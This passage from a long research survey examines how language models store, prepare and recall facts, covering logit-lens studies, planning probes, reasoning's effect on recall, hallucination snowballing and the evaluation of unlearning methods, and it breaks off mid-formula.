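The late suppression in these lists also differs from the drop in GPT-2. It targets particular words because they are already in the text, and it depends on attention to them. "Paris" doesn't appear in the France prompt, so this mechanism would suppress it only after the model had written it once. The study used the logit lens and one wording per model and type of list. It excluded lists with errors, so it can't show what happens when the model fails to find a second answer.

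### Whether models prepare later words in advance

A model can store an answer for later only if the state at one position contains information about words beyond the next one. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for such information in GPT-J. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the model writes "New" and then "York". They copied the state at "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model still went on to write "York". Ordinary prompts recovered little of this information, so they trained an artificial prompt of ten vectors for each layer to recover more.

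With the trained prompt, predictions of the token after the next one matched GPT-J's own choice in more than 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for guessing from pairs of adjacent words. These predictions matched most often when they used states from the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to recover from the last layer. Results were no better for multi-token names, such as those of people or places, than for other text. For "Marty McFly from", some late-layer states at "from" led to "Back to the Future", the film in which he appears.

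In these tests, Pal and colleagues gave the model the words in between. For the France prompt, the method would supply "the city of" and test whether the state from "is" leads to "Paris". The state could do so without containing "Paris", because GPT-J could recall the capital again from a state that contains only "France". The success rate was 95% when GPT-J gave its next token more than 90% probability, but only 26% when the probability was below 30%. If "the" is only slightly more probable than "Paris", the rest of the sentence is probably harder to predict from the state from "is".

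Information about later words can get into a state in two ways, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that doesn't help with the next token but will help later. Breadcrumbs are features that the model computes for the next token anyway and that also turn out to be useful later. The difference comes from training, which changes the weights to reduce the total penalty over all positions. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ for the penalty at position $j$, the training signal is

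$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j>i$ reward work at one position that helps at a later one. Wu and colleagues call training without these terms myopic training. A model the size of GPT-2 small reached an average penalty of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could use nothing from earlier positions did much worse, at 5.33. GPT-2 small therefore relies heavily on earlier positions but gains little from being trained to prepare information there for later use.

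The method can detect preparation when a task requires it. In one version of an artificial task that was too hard to compute in one step, ordinary models had an error of 0.003, while myopic models had an error of 1.03, not much better than always answering zero (1.26). On ordinary text, the gap between ordinary and myopic models grew with model size in the Pythia family, up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the result for GPT-2 small may not hold for larger models.

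No later position uses the last layer's additions, so their terms with $j>i$ are zero even in ordinary training. Training shapes these additions only by how well they predict the next token. Lowering "Paris" in favour of "the" doesn't raise the loss on later tokens, because the training text is fixed whatever the model predicts. This is another reason not to interpret the late drop as a decision about the fact.

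Even under myopic training, the model computes "Paris" at "is" as a candidate for the next word, which leaves a breadcrumb that later positions may use. There is little reason to think that GPT-2 small also stores the name specifically for later use. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumb explanation for Gemma 2. Features that serve the next token contributed more to predicting later tokens than features that serve only later positions did.

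How far ahead a model encodes its output depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar mostly encoded the next few tokens before writing the first, while models trained to find paths encoded much more about later steps. Completing a sentence about a capital is probably more like the grammar task, because each word narrows down the next and the model has no long route to work out.

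Information about a later word may also have no effect on the text. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) therefore counts something as planning only if an internal feature both points to the later token and influences the words before it. A high lens reading for "Paris" at "is" meets at most the first condition. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applied a similar test with activation patching and found only one model, Gemma-3-27B, in which a line break came to control later text. The influence moved from the last word of the line to the line break around layer 30, roughly halfway through the model. An answer present that early leaves later positions many layers in which to use it, unlike one that appears in layer 10 or 11 of 12.

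Sometimes a small word does depend on the noun after it. English uses "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound, so a model must anticipate the next word to choose the article. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested this in three chat models with one to three billion parameters. They could predict the word after the article within five guesses about 90% of the time, using a late-layer state at the position where the model chooses the article. Changing the part of that state that indicates whether the coming word starts with a vowel sound switched the article in about 84–90% of cases at the best layers.

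A model can therefore predict a specific noun before it writes the preceding article. However, Kim and Lee selected examples in which the model predicted both the article and the noun correctly, and choosing between "a" and "an" directly requires predicting what comes next. By contrast, "the" can come before "city", "capital" or "largest", so the model can write it without having determined how the sentence ends. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model uses its earlier prediction at the next position or computes the noun again.

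### The word about to come and the final answer

In longer texts, researchers can distinguish the next name a model will write from its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, had models reason in writing about puzzles with several possible answers. From texts that ended with the correct answer, they took the model's internal state just before it first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained two classifiers of the same design on these states, one to identify the next candidate mentioned and the other to identify the final answer.

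In the last layer of Qwen3.5-4B, the next mention was readable in 96.6% of cases (23.4% by chance) and the final answer in 22.1% (18.6% by chance). Results were similar between layers 20 and 28, at 91–97% for the next mention and about 20–21% for the final answer. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with 86.7% for the next mention and 24.0% for the final answer.

The final answer became readable only shortly before Qwen wrote it in its conclusion. The reader found it in 18.2% of cases sixteen tokens before Qwen wrote it, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens afterward, the rate fell to 38.9%. A successful reading just before an answer may therefore show only that the model is about to write it.

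A weak reader could have missed an answer that was present. To check this, Han and colleagues added the right answer's vector to each state in Qwen. At a tenth of full strength, the reader's accuracy rose to 31.7%, so it could detect a fairly weak signal of that form. It might still miss an answer that the model encodes differently.

The puzzles also differ from the France prompt in that Llama needed written reasoning to do better than chance, while GPT-2 can recall "Paris" in a single run. Llama was right in 17.8% of cases without written reasoning and 51.1% with it. Halfway through the reasoning, it may not have had a final answer to store.

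The result was the opposite on exam questions. Han and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason about multiple-choice questions from MMLU and used a reader that could draw on all the text so far. At layer 22, the reader's accuracy was 23.0 percentage points above the baseline for the next option mentioned and 62.8 points above for the final answer. Before the model had mentioned any option by letter, accuracy for the final answer was already 40.2 points above the baseline.

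This could mean that models have an answer early when a question mostly needs recall. But the two experiments differed in the model, the task, the positions and the reader, and Han and colleagues could not determine which of these differences reversed the result. Their attempt at a matched comparison failed because some readers did not train properly. Readers also cannot always detect an early answer on exam questions. In a separate test at the end of an MMLU prompt, before any reasoning, a simpler reader found the final answer in 26.6% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

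In an exploratory intervention on the puzzles, Han and colleagues replaced Qwen's layer-20 state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position in the same text. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without replacement.

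The first effect is mostly expected, since the state just before a name has to contain what the model needs to write it. The second is more relevant to the France prompt. The replacement changed one state but left the puzzle and the earlier reasoning in place, so the model could still use them to work out the right answer. Similarly, GPT-2 can still read "France" after writing "the", whatever happened to "Paris" at the position of "is". Blocking "of" from attending to "is", while leaving "France" accessible, would test whether the state at "is" contributes anything more.

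## How often further words bring the fact back, and when they fail to

GPT-2's architecture allows it to state a fact later in its output when its first word did not, but doesn't determine how often this happens. The largest measurements come from newer models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is usually far longer than "the city of", but both come between the question and the answer, so the reasoning can show whether extra text helps a model state a simple fact.

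### Simple questions with and without reasoning

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights: Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Each model answered 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 template-based questions from EntityQuestions. Most of the questions ask for a single fact, such as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, so they require little step-by-step reasoning.

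The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples for a question are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A question with one correct answer in 100 samples scores 1% at $k=1$, 10% at $k=10$ and 100% at $k=100$.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as $k$ grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, the score nearly doubled at some values of $k$. Direct answering didn't catch up within 100 samples, so reasoning must have produced some answers that direct answering almost never gave, rather than only making likely answers likelier. Lucky guesses can also raise the score when $k$ is high, especially if the answer is a year. They are less of a concern for the EntityQuestions results, because Gekhman and colleagues chose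 only types of question with many possible answers.

### Filler text in place of reasoning

Reasoning could help through its content, or only by giving the model more token positions at which to compute. To separate the two, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. One copy of the sentence consistently helped less than the full-length filler, so the gain does not come only from running the model in reasoning mode. They call the effect a computational buffer, meaning that the model uses the positions of meaningless tokens for internal computation.

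The filler adds positions where the model can look things up in parallel, but it does not make any chain of steps longer. A result from the last layer can return to the first only through a word that the model chooses, and here the experimenter supplies the words. The paper, however, describes the buffer as a way around the limited depth of a single run.

Real reasoning reached 27.9% and 56.9% in a single attempt, so filler alone seems to account for at least three quarters of the gain from reasoning. But over the whole range of $k$, no amount of filler matched real reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler increased until about 2,048 tokens, then shrank at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

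The buffer is probably a minor factor for "the city of Paris", because the opening adds only three positions, about as many as one copy of "Let me think." Gekhman and colleagues also note that early experiments found no benefit from filler in models without today's training in reasoning, which GPT-2 also lacks.

### Related facts as a prompt to memory

The content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues had a language model extract a short list of facts from each reasoning text, and gave Gemini-2.5-Flash this list in place of the full text. Gemini answered clearly more questions correctly with the list than with meaningless text of similar length, even with reasoning switched off. On EntityQuestions, the list worked as well as the full reasoning when Gemini received it in reasoning mode. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, because recalling related facts makes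 the missing one easier to recall.

One question asks for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. Given a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. This question partly tests counting, so it is not the clearest illustration of priming. Gekhman and colleagues removed statements that answered the question outright from the lists, but they kept other mentions of the same name. In some cases, the model may therefore have picked the answer from the list instead of recalling it.

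The model produces these facts itself, and some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash check them with web search and compared reasoning texts whose facts were all correct with texts that contained at least one false statement:

| Question set | Correct answers after only true facts | Correct answers after at least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
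| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this difference could come from hard questions, which make both the reasoning and the answer worse. Within each question, answers were still correct less often after false facts, but the gap was smaller. This doesn't prove the false fact caused the wrong answer, since one confused recollection could produce both. In a simulation that kept only reasoning with correct facts, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 27.9% to 31.3%, so most of the model's errors on these questions have some other cause.

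### Stored facts that a model does not state

Further words can bring a fact back only if the model has stored it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has but cannot recall. They tested 13 models, with eight answers per question, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

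A fact counted as encoded if the model could complete it in its original setting. The model received the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and had to continue it or answer a question about the next detail. Reasoning was switched off for this test, so that the model could not derive the answer from other facts. To count as known, the fact also had to survive four ordinary questions without the passage, two in each direction. One direction asks where Oasis first played, and the other asks which band first played at the Boardwalk. If $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers to question $q$, the two conditions are

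$$\text{encoded: } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for at least one } q\in\mathcal{E}_f,\qquad \text{known: } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for every } q\in\mathcal{Q}_f$$

where $\mathcal{E}_f$ contains the two tasks with the passage and $\mathcal{Q}_f$ the four questions without it.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, among the strongest models at the time, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning and 11–12% with it. The 26–34% range is partly due to the strict definition, which counts a fact as not recalled if the model fails any one of the four questions.

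The hundred-word passage about Oasis can do more than reveal what the weights contain, because the related facts in it may prime the answer just as the model's own reasoning does. "Encoded" therefore means that the model can produce the fact with suitable help. This is still relevant to GPT-2, because it shows that a failed first attempt is weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights.

Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, and 5–15% of the facts they had not encoded (or up to 20%, according to another passage of the paper). The second group serves as a control, because a model could also reach the right answer by a lucky guess or by working it out from other knowledge, without having stored the fact. If these were the main causes, the two rates should have been similar. The much higher rate for encoded facts suggests that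 reasoning mostly helps a model reach something it has stored.

However, the control group is small, with only about 40 to 110 facts if a model has encoded 95–98% of the 2,150. Those facts are probably also more obscure, and a model may lack the surrounding knowledge needed to work them out. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this second point but consider recall the simpler explanation for single facts.

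Rare facts show the difference between storage and recall most clearly. For Gemini-3-Pro, the results by how often people visit the Wikipedia page were:

| | Least visited fifth of pages | Most visited fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded facts | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Gain from reasoning, in percentage points | 20.1 | 11.3 |

The model had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones but recalled far fewer of the rare ones, and reasoning helped most where direct recall was worst. Reversed questions, which run against the order of the original text, show a similar pattern. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its encoded facts on these questions and 82.9% on questions that followed the original order. Reasoning raised these figures by 19 and 12 points, respectively. The reversed questions were no harder when the models only had to pick the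 answer from a list.

### Other first words

Earlier work suggested that answers starting with the most probable first token understate what a model can do. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) had a model start its answer with each of its ten most probable first tokens, then continue each with the most probable next token at every step. One task asked whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year. PaLM-2 Large, a Google base model, got 57% right when it started with its most probable first token, compared with about 50% for guessing.

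With the most probable opening, the model said that Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year. With another opening, it wrote "1964, an even year." The model could therefore produce the year, but its most probable opening led it to answer "odd" without stating the year first.

Choosing among the ten continuations requires a criterion that does not depend on the correct answer. Wang and Zhou measured how far the most probable token was ahead of the runner-up when the model wrote its final answer:

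$$\Delta=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left(p_t^{(1)}-p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

The sum runs over the $m$ tokens of the answer, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities at each token. Choosing the continuation with the largest gap raised accuracy to 95%, compared with 55% for choosing the one with the highest overall probability. The model could write the useful continuations but did not rank them above the others. On maths problems, ordinary random sampling rarely found them because the first token varied too little.

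The task requires the model to recall the year and then decide whether it is even. The result therefore shows that stating the year first helps, but not that the model lost a single fact and then recovered it.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked for the correct answer among the model's most probable first tokens. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which one of the $k$ most probable tokens matches the answer. For Llama 3 8B on questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Hits@k rose from 17.2% at $k=1$ to 57.9% at $k=5$. In one example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives "Olympia" a high score.

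These figures overstate how often the answer is available. A token counts as a match if it shares any three consecutive letters with the answer, so "ton" would match "Boston". The model's ordinary accuracy was at most 9.8% on any part of the dataset, compared with 17.2% for Hits@1, and the loose matching rule probably explains part of the difference. The figures also are not compared with results for wrong answers of the same type, such as the decoys in the PopQA experiments described earlier.

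A second experiment by Tao and colleagues is more informative because it counts complete answers. Their prompts allowed the model to reply "unsure". Blocking that reply raised accuracy on the most common DBpedia subjects from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B, so some "unsure" replies had replaced a correct answer. But the smaller model gained far less than its Hits@5 score would suggest, and blocking "unsure" presumably also produced more false answers. Unlike "the", "unsure" usually ends the reply, so the answer cannot appear later in it.

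### Answers that a thousand samples did not contain

Trying more first words or drawing more samples does not always bring the fact back. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model produced 1,000 randomly sampled answers per question, plus its most probable one. A linear probe then estimated whether each answer was correct from the model's internal state after the question and that answer.

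They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. If $A$ is the set of correct candidates, $B$ the set of wrong ones and $S(q,a)$ the score of answer $a$ to question $q$, then

$$K_q=\frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,b)\right]$$

The sum counts the pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Knowledge is hidden if a score based on internal states ranks the answers better than any score based on the model's output probabilities. On average, $K$ was 40% higher for the probe than for the best output score, with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

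One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The full name "Volvo Buses" had almost no probability and never appeared in 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked it first, ahead of "Volvo" and all the BMW answers.

On average, all 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of the questions, so the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates by hand. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced a correct one. The share fell to 7.2% when the model also had to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

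Most of the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples probably had less than about a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one sample. An answer with probability $p$ is absent from all 1,000 with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is about 5% for $p=0.003$.

The probe scores an answer that has already been supplied, so the task is closer to recognizing a name than to recalling it. The inserted name was also the only candidate that did not come from the model. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also inserted equally unfamiliar wrong names and the probe had rejected them. Still, they trained the probe on separate questions, so it could not simply have memorized the answers.

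These results show limits to what sampling can achieve, but they don't rule out that a model could reach the answer by writing related facts first. The samples were short, direct answers, which left no room for that. The later results in *Thinking to Recall* suggest that reasoning makes some answers of this kind reachable, although that study used other, more capable models.

### Defending a false first word

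Further words can also make things worse. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98.4% of ChatGPT's replies and 95.7% of GPT-4's.

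Most of these answers were wrong, and the models went on to justify them. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 is not prime and that it equals 13 × 745. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications when shown them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call it snowballing when a model commits to a false answer and then supports it with claims that it would otherwise recognize as false.

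The same first word thus gives a false answer and makes further false statements the most natural continuation. Sampling with more randomness did not reduce the problem much. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit an error and revise its answer in only a few cases.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question eliminated errors on the senator questions and left error rates of at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flights. With this instruction, the model no longer begins with a verdict, but it also gets more tokens to compute with and states intermediate results, so it is unclear which of these changes helped. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers again contained snowballed claims, now based on errors within the reasoning.

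These questions differ from the France prompt in that there may have been no correct answer in the middle layers to suppress. Zhang and colleagues chose them because they expected that a model could not solve them in a single run. A model can also correctly reject 13 as a factor of 9677 without being able to determine that 9677 is prime. The correct answer was the same for every question in a set, for example always "Yes" for the primes, so a general preference for "No" would look like widespread error. The study is good evidence about what follows a false first word, but not about why the model produced that word.

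### One prompt with two outcomes

A more recent experiment comes closer to the case of capital cities. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 prompts, at least two continuations were correct and at least two were false. After "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", for instance, the model sometimes wrote the correct answer, "Naypyidaw", and sometimes "Yangon", the country's largest city.

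Akarlar found that the predictions in correct and false runs were identical before the first generated token and usually clearly different right after it. He concludes that the model commits to an answer early. But the runs share a prompt, so their predictions had to be identical at first, and it is hardly surprising that they differ once the texts contain different words. For Myanmar, the first token is already part of one city's name or the other's.

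He then copied single internal states from one run to another shortly after the two diverged. A state from a false run turned a correct run false in up to 87.5% of trials, while a state from a correct run corrected a false one in at most 33.3%. In Akarlar's account, a model falls into a false answer more easily than it recovers from one.

The evidence for this asymmetry is weak. New samples without any intervention were correct in only 10.4% of cases, so an arbitrary disturbance could also have produced many false answers. Akarlar controlled for this in the repairs, where a state from an unrelated correct run succeeded in 12.5% of trials, but he reports no equivalent control for the damage. Each result also comes from only 24 trials. The same repair, copying one state at layer 20, succeeded in 12.5%, 20.8% or 29.2% of trials depending on the experiment. His claim that longer interventions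 work better is based on a rise from 12.5% to 33.3%, much of which falls within that range.

### Training that favours stock answers

Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task such as answering questions, can make false first words more common even when the weights contain the right answer. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) studied fine-tuning on questions about obscure subjects in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. A model that has barely learned who Edwin Wallock was can still reduce its errors by learning that the answer to questions about occupations is often "actor". It may later give the same answer for people whose occupation it does know. Such answers are generic, but unlike "the", they take the place of the right answer.

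Ghosal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simplified transformer with one layer. In this model, the strength of a stored fact is

$$S(s,r,a)=\phi(a)^{\top}W_V\,\phi(s)$$

where $\phi$ turns a token into a vector, $s$ is the subject, $r$ is the type of fact, $a$ is the answer and $W_V$ is the matrix that stores the associations. A separate matrix, $W_{KQ}$, controls how much attention the model pays to the subject and how much to the type of question. Even if $W_V$ contains every fact, some choices of $W_{KQ}$ make the model answer wrongly. An error occurs when attention to the subject falls to $d/S(s,r,a)$ or below, where $d$ is a constant, so weakly stored facts fail first. Training on such facts lowers attention to the subject for all questions of the same type.

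To test the prediction, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama-7B on questions with only three different answers: "USA", "soccer" and "actor". They trained one on well-known subjects and the other on obscure ones. On questions with other answers, the version trained on well-known subjects got 44.5% right and the version trained on obscure subjects got 37.4%, up from 20.1% before fine-tuning. The version trained on obscure subjects also attended less to the subject of the question, as the theory predicts.

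Lower attention to the subject could also obstruct the route back to a fact, because a later position has to read "France" to look up the capital again. The one-layer model suggests otherwise. Fine-tuning changes its attention weights by an amount proportional to

$$\left(\phi(s)-\phi(p_r)\right)\phi(p_r)^{\top}$$

where $p_r$ is the last token of the question. The final factor means that the change takes effect only when the model reads from that token. The vectors of different tokens are perpendicular in this model, so another word in the last position would read the subject with unchanged attention. An opening such as "the" could then get around the problem. In real models the vectors overlap and many layers interact, and Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether an opening word restores access.

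### An open place and a filled one

The experiments suggest that a fact is more likely to return after an opening that leaves room for it, such as "the", than after a false answer, such as "Rome", but none of them measured this directly. A direct comparison would use the same model and the same facts, and estimate how often "Paris" follows each opening, which is $P_{n-1}(A\mid x,w)$ for the two values of $w$ in the earlier notation.

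Without that comparison, the difference could arise partly because different facts lead to different first words. A model that writes "Rome" may be less able to recall the capital of France than one that writes "the", so it would recover the answer less often regardless of how its first word affected the rest of the sentence. The studies also use different models and tasks, which range from recalling a single name to testing whether a number is prime.

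Snowballing is the clearest reason to expect a real effect. Once a model has written "Rome", it would have to correct itself to name Paris, and such corrections are rare in most writing. Wang and Zhou describe a similar case in arithmetic, where a model that had started its answer with the wrong number, "5", was much less likely to reach the right one, even when they tried other tokens at later steps.

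But a free place is not enough. In the Nicolas Cage example, one continuation began "He was born in an" and ended correctly with "even year", but the gap between the model's two most probable tokens at the answer was 0.0, so the choice was close to chance. When the continuation included "1964", the gap was at least 0.949. Another neutral opening, "Nicolas Cage was born in an", led to the wrong answer. Both openings delayed the answer by several words but added nothing to help the model find it.

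The Myanmar prompt comes closest to "the city of" because it contains the words "a city called", which only a name can naturally follow. Yet 17 of the 20 samples gave a false answer and only three were correct. Such wording does not favour the right city over a wrong one. In GPT-2 XL, "the city of" could lead to "Paris" because the model already ranked Paris well above other cities. If a model ranks a wrong city highest, the same wording may only delay the error.

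## What removal from the weights looks like

Unlearning is meant to remove a fact from a model's weights, unlike any of the experiments so far. Its results can therefore be compared with GPT-2 XL's low score for "Paris".

### A model that never saw the data

To judge whether unlearning has worked, we need to know what the model should resemble afterwards. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that it should resemble a model trained from scratch without the data in question. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part to forget, and $\Theta_S$ the model that results from training on a dataset $S$. Exact unlearning then means

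$$\mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D,F)\big)=\mathcal{L}\big(\Theta_{D\setminus F}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution over possible weights. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data usually end with different weights. Large models can rarely meet this standard exactly, and most methods aim for a small distance between the two sides.

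The standard is about removing data, so if a fact also appears in the remaining data, the retrained model will still output it, and so should a correctly unlearned one. If the fact appears nowhere else, the retrained model may still output plausible answers, some of which will be right. For example, when prompted for an unfamiliar writer's birthplace, it may name a plausible city. It may also output "the" because that word fits the prompt, as any model may, so a generic token is not a sign that a fact is absent. The better sign is that the right answer has no advantage over other answers of the same kind, whereas GPT-2 ranks "Paris" far above most of its vocabulary.

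A low output probability therefore doesn't meet the standard. A model that refuses every question about a writer gives the right answers almost no probability, but it behaves less like the retrained model than a model that guesses and is sometimes right. Yoon and colleagues list techniques that researchers call unlearning even though the techniques have other aims. Some lower the probability of chosen outputs, some scramble internal states, and others overwrite one answer with another or train the model to refuse. Yoon and colleagues accept that developers often need only to keep a model from stating something, but they want a different name for that.

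Famous facts are particularly hard to unlearn in the strict sense. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. So many documents imply the capital without stating it that nobody could list everything that belongs in $F$. Retraining a large model without those documents would also be very expensive.

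Many experiments therefore use invented facts. TOFU, a common benchmark, consists of questions about fictional authors. Researchers fine-tune one model on all the authors and another on all except the ones to be forgotten. The second model takes little compute to train and serves as a reference that never learned the facts about them.

### Asking many times

The simplest way to look for a remaining fact is to sample many answers. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 replies. Sampling doesn't change the model or give it any information, so the tester can't have supplied the answer.

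However, a model can also produce the correct answer by chance. Suppose an invented author was born in one of 80 equally plausible years. A model that has never read about her picks the right year 1.25% of the time, so it has a 72% chance of naming that year at least once in 100 samples. The number of correct samples is therefore only meaningful when compared with the same number for the reference model, or with how often the unlearned model names each of the wrong years.

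If a model reasons in writing before it replies, a test for removal should check the reasoning too, because training that penalizes an answer in the reply doesn't necessarily remove it from the reasoning.

A thousand wrong answers sampled from a model show only that the right answer is improbable, as in the earlier experiments on hidden knowledge. Relearning and restoration, which change the model's weights or internal states, can find facts that sampling misses, but they also make it easier for the tester to put the answer into the model.

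### Relearning from other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of information. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if the two share no information:

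$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

By this standard, if the organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way. It is stricter than the retraining standard when the fact also appears in data the model may keep.

Their test uses a set of facts that don't reveal one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After unlearning the whole set, they train the model again on four fifths of it and then ask about the remaining fifth. Learning when one event happened doesn't tell the model when another did, so better answers on the remaining fifth must come from what the weights still contain. They measure

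$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One trains the model to predict the target texts badly while still predicting other texts well. Another, called RMU, distorts the model's internal states when it processes the target texts. The third trains the model on wrong answers.

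For facts learned in pretraining, including the years of major 20th-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, in versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. Accuracy on the years was still high after retraining even when stronger unlearning with RMU had reduced accuracy on other material to 25%.

The multiple-choice questions had four options each, so a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 80%, guessing would count as 31% recovery, which is still far below 88%.

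The results were different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is close to what guessing would produce. These methods may have removed the birthdays, or the retraining may have failed to recover birthdays that were still stored in the weights. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model more superficially than pretraining does, which would make its effects easier to reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, but the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks like TOFU, which also use facts taught by fine-tuning.

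They also built a model in which the facts were certainly still present after unlearning. They first taught it the birthdays with the second half of its layers fixed, and it reached 98% accuracy. They then fixed the first half and changed only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining the model on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

Of the unlearning experiments here, this one is the closest to the late drop in GPT-2, because early layers keep the fact and late layers stop it from reaching the output. But training had changed this model's late layers to suppress particular birthdays, whereas GPT-2's last layer pushes towards common words regardless of the country.

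*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six unlearning methods and found a similar difficulty. With some methods, emphasizing keywords was enough to bring back the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Others disrupted the processing of every token in a prompt and caused much wider forgetting.

### Reading one model's states with another

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) tested whether the internal states of unlearned models still contain facts about TOFU's fictional authors. They took an unlearned model's state at the positions where it predicts the answer, copied it into the model that had learned about all the fictional authors, and ran that model's remaining layers. If the copied state still contains the fact, the answer should remain likely.

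The receiving model knows the fact itself, so it could look the answer up again after the copy. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues made the same copy from the reference model, which had never read about these authors. Let $s$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in the receiving model, and let $\Delta_l$ be the fall in $s$ after a copy at layer $l$. The score is

$$\text{erasure}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}\; r_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}},\qquad r_l=\min\!\left(1,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}}\right)\right)$$

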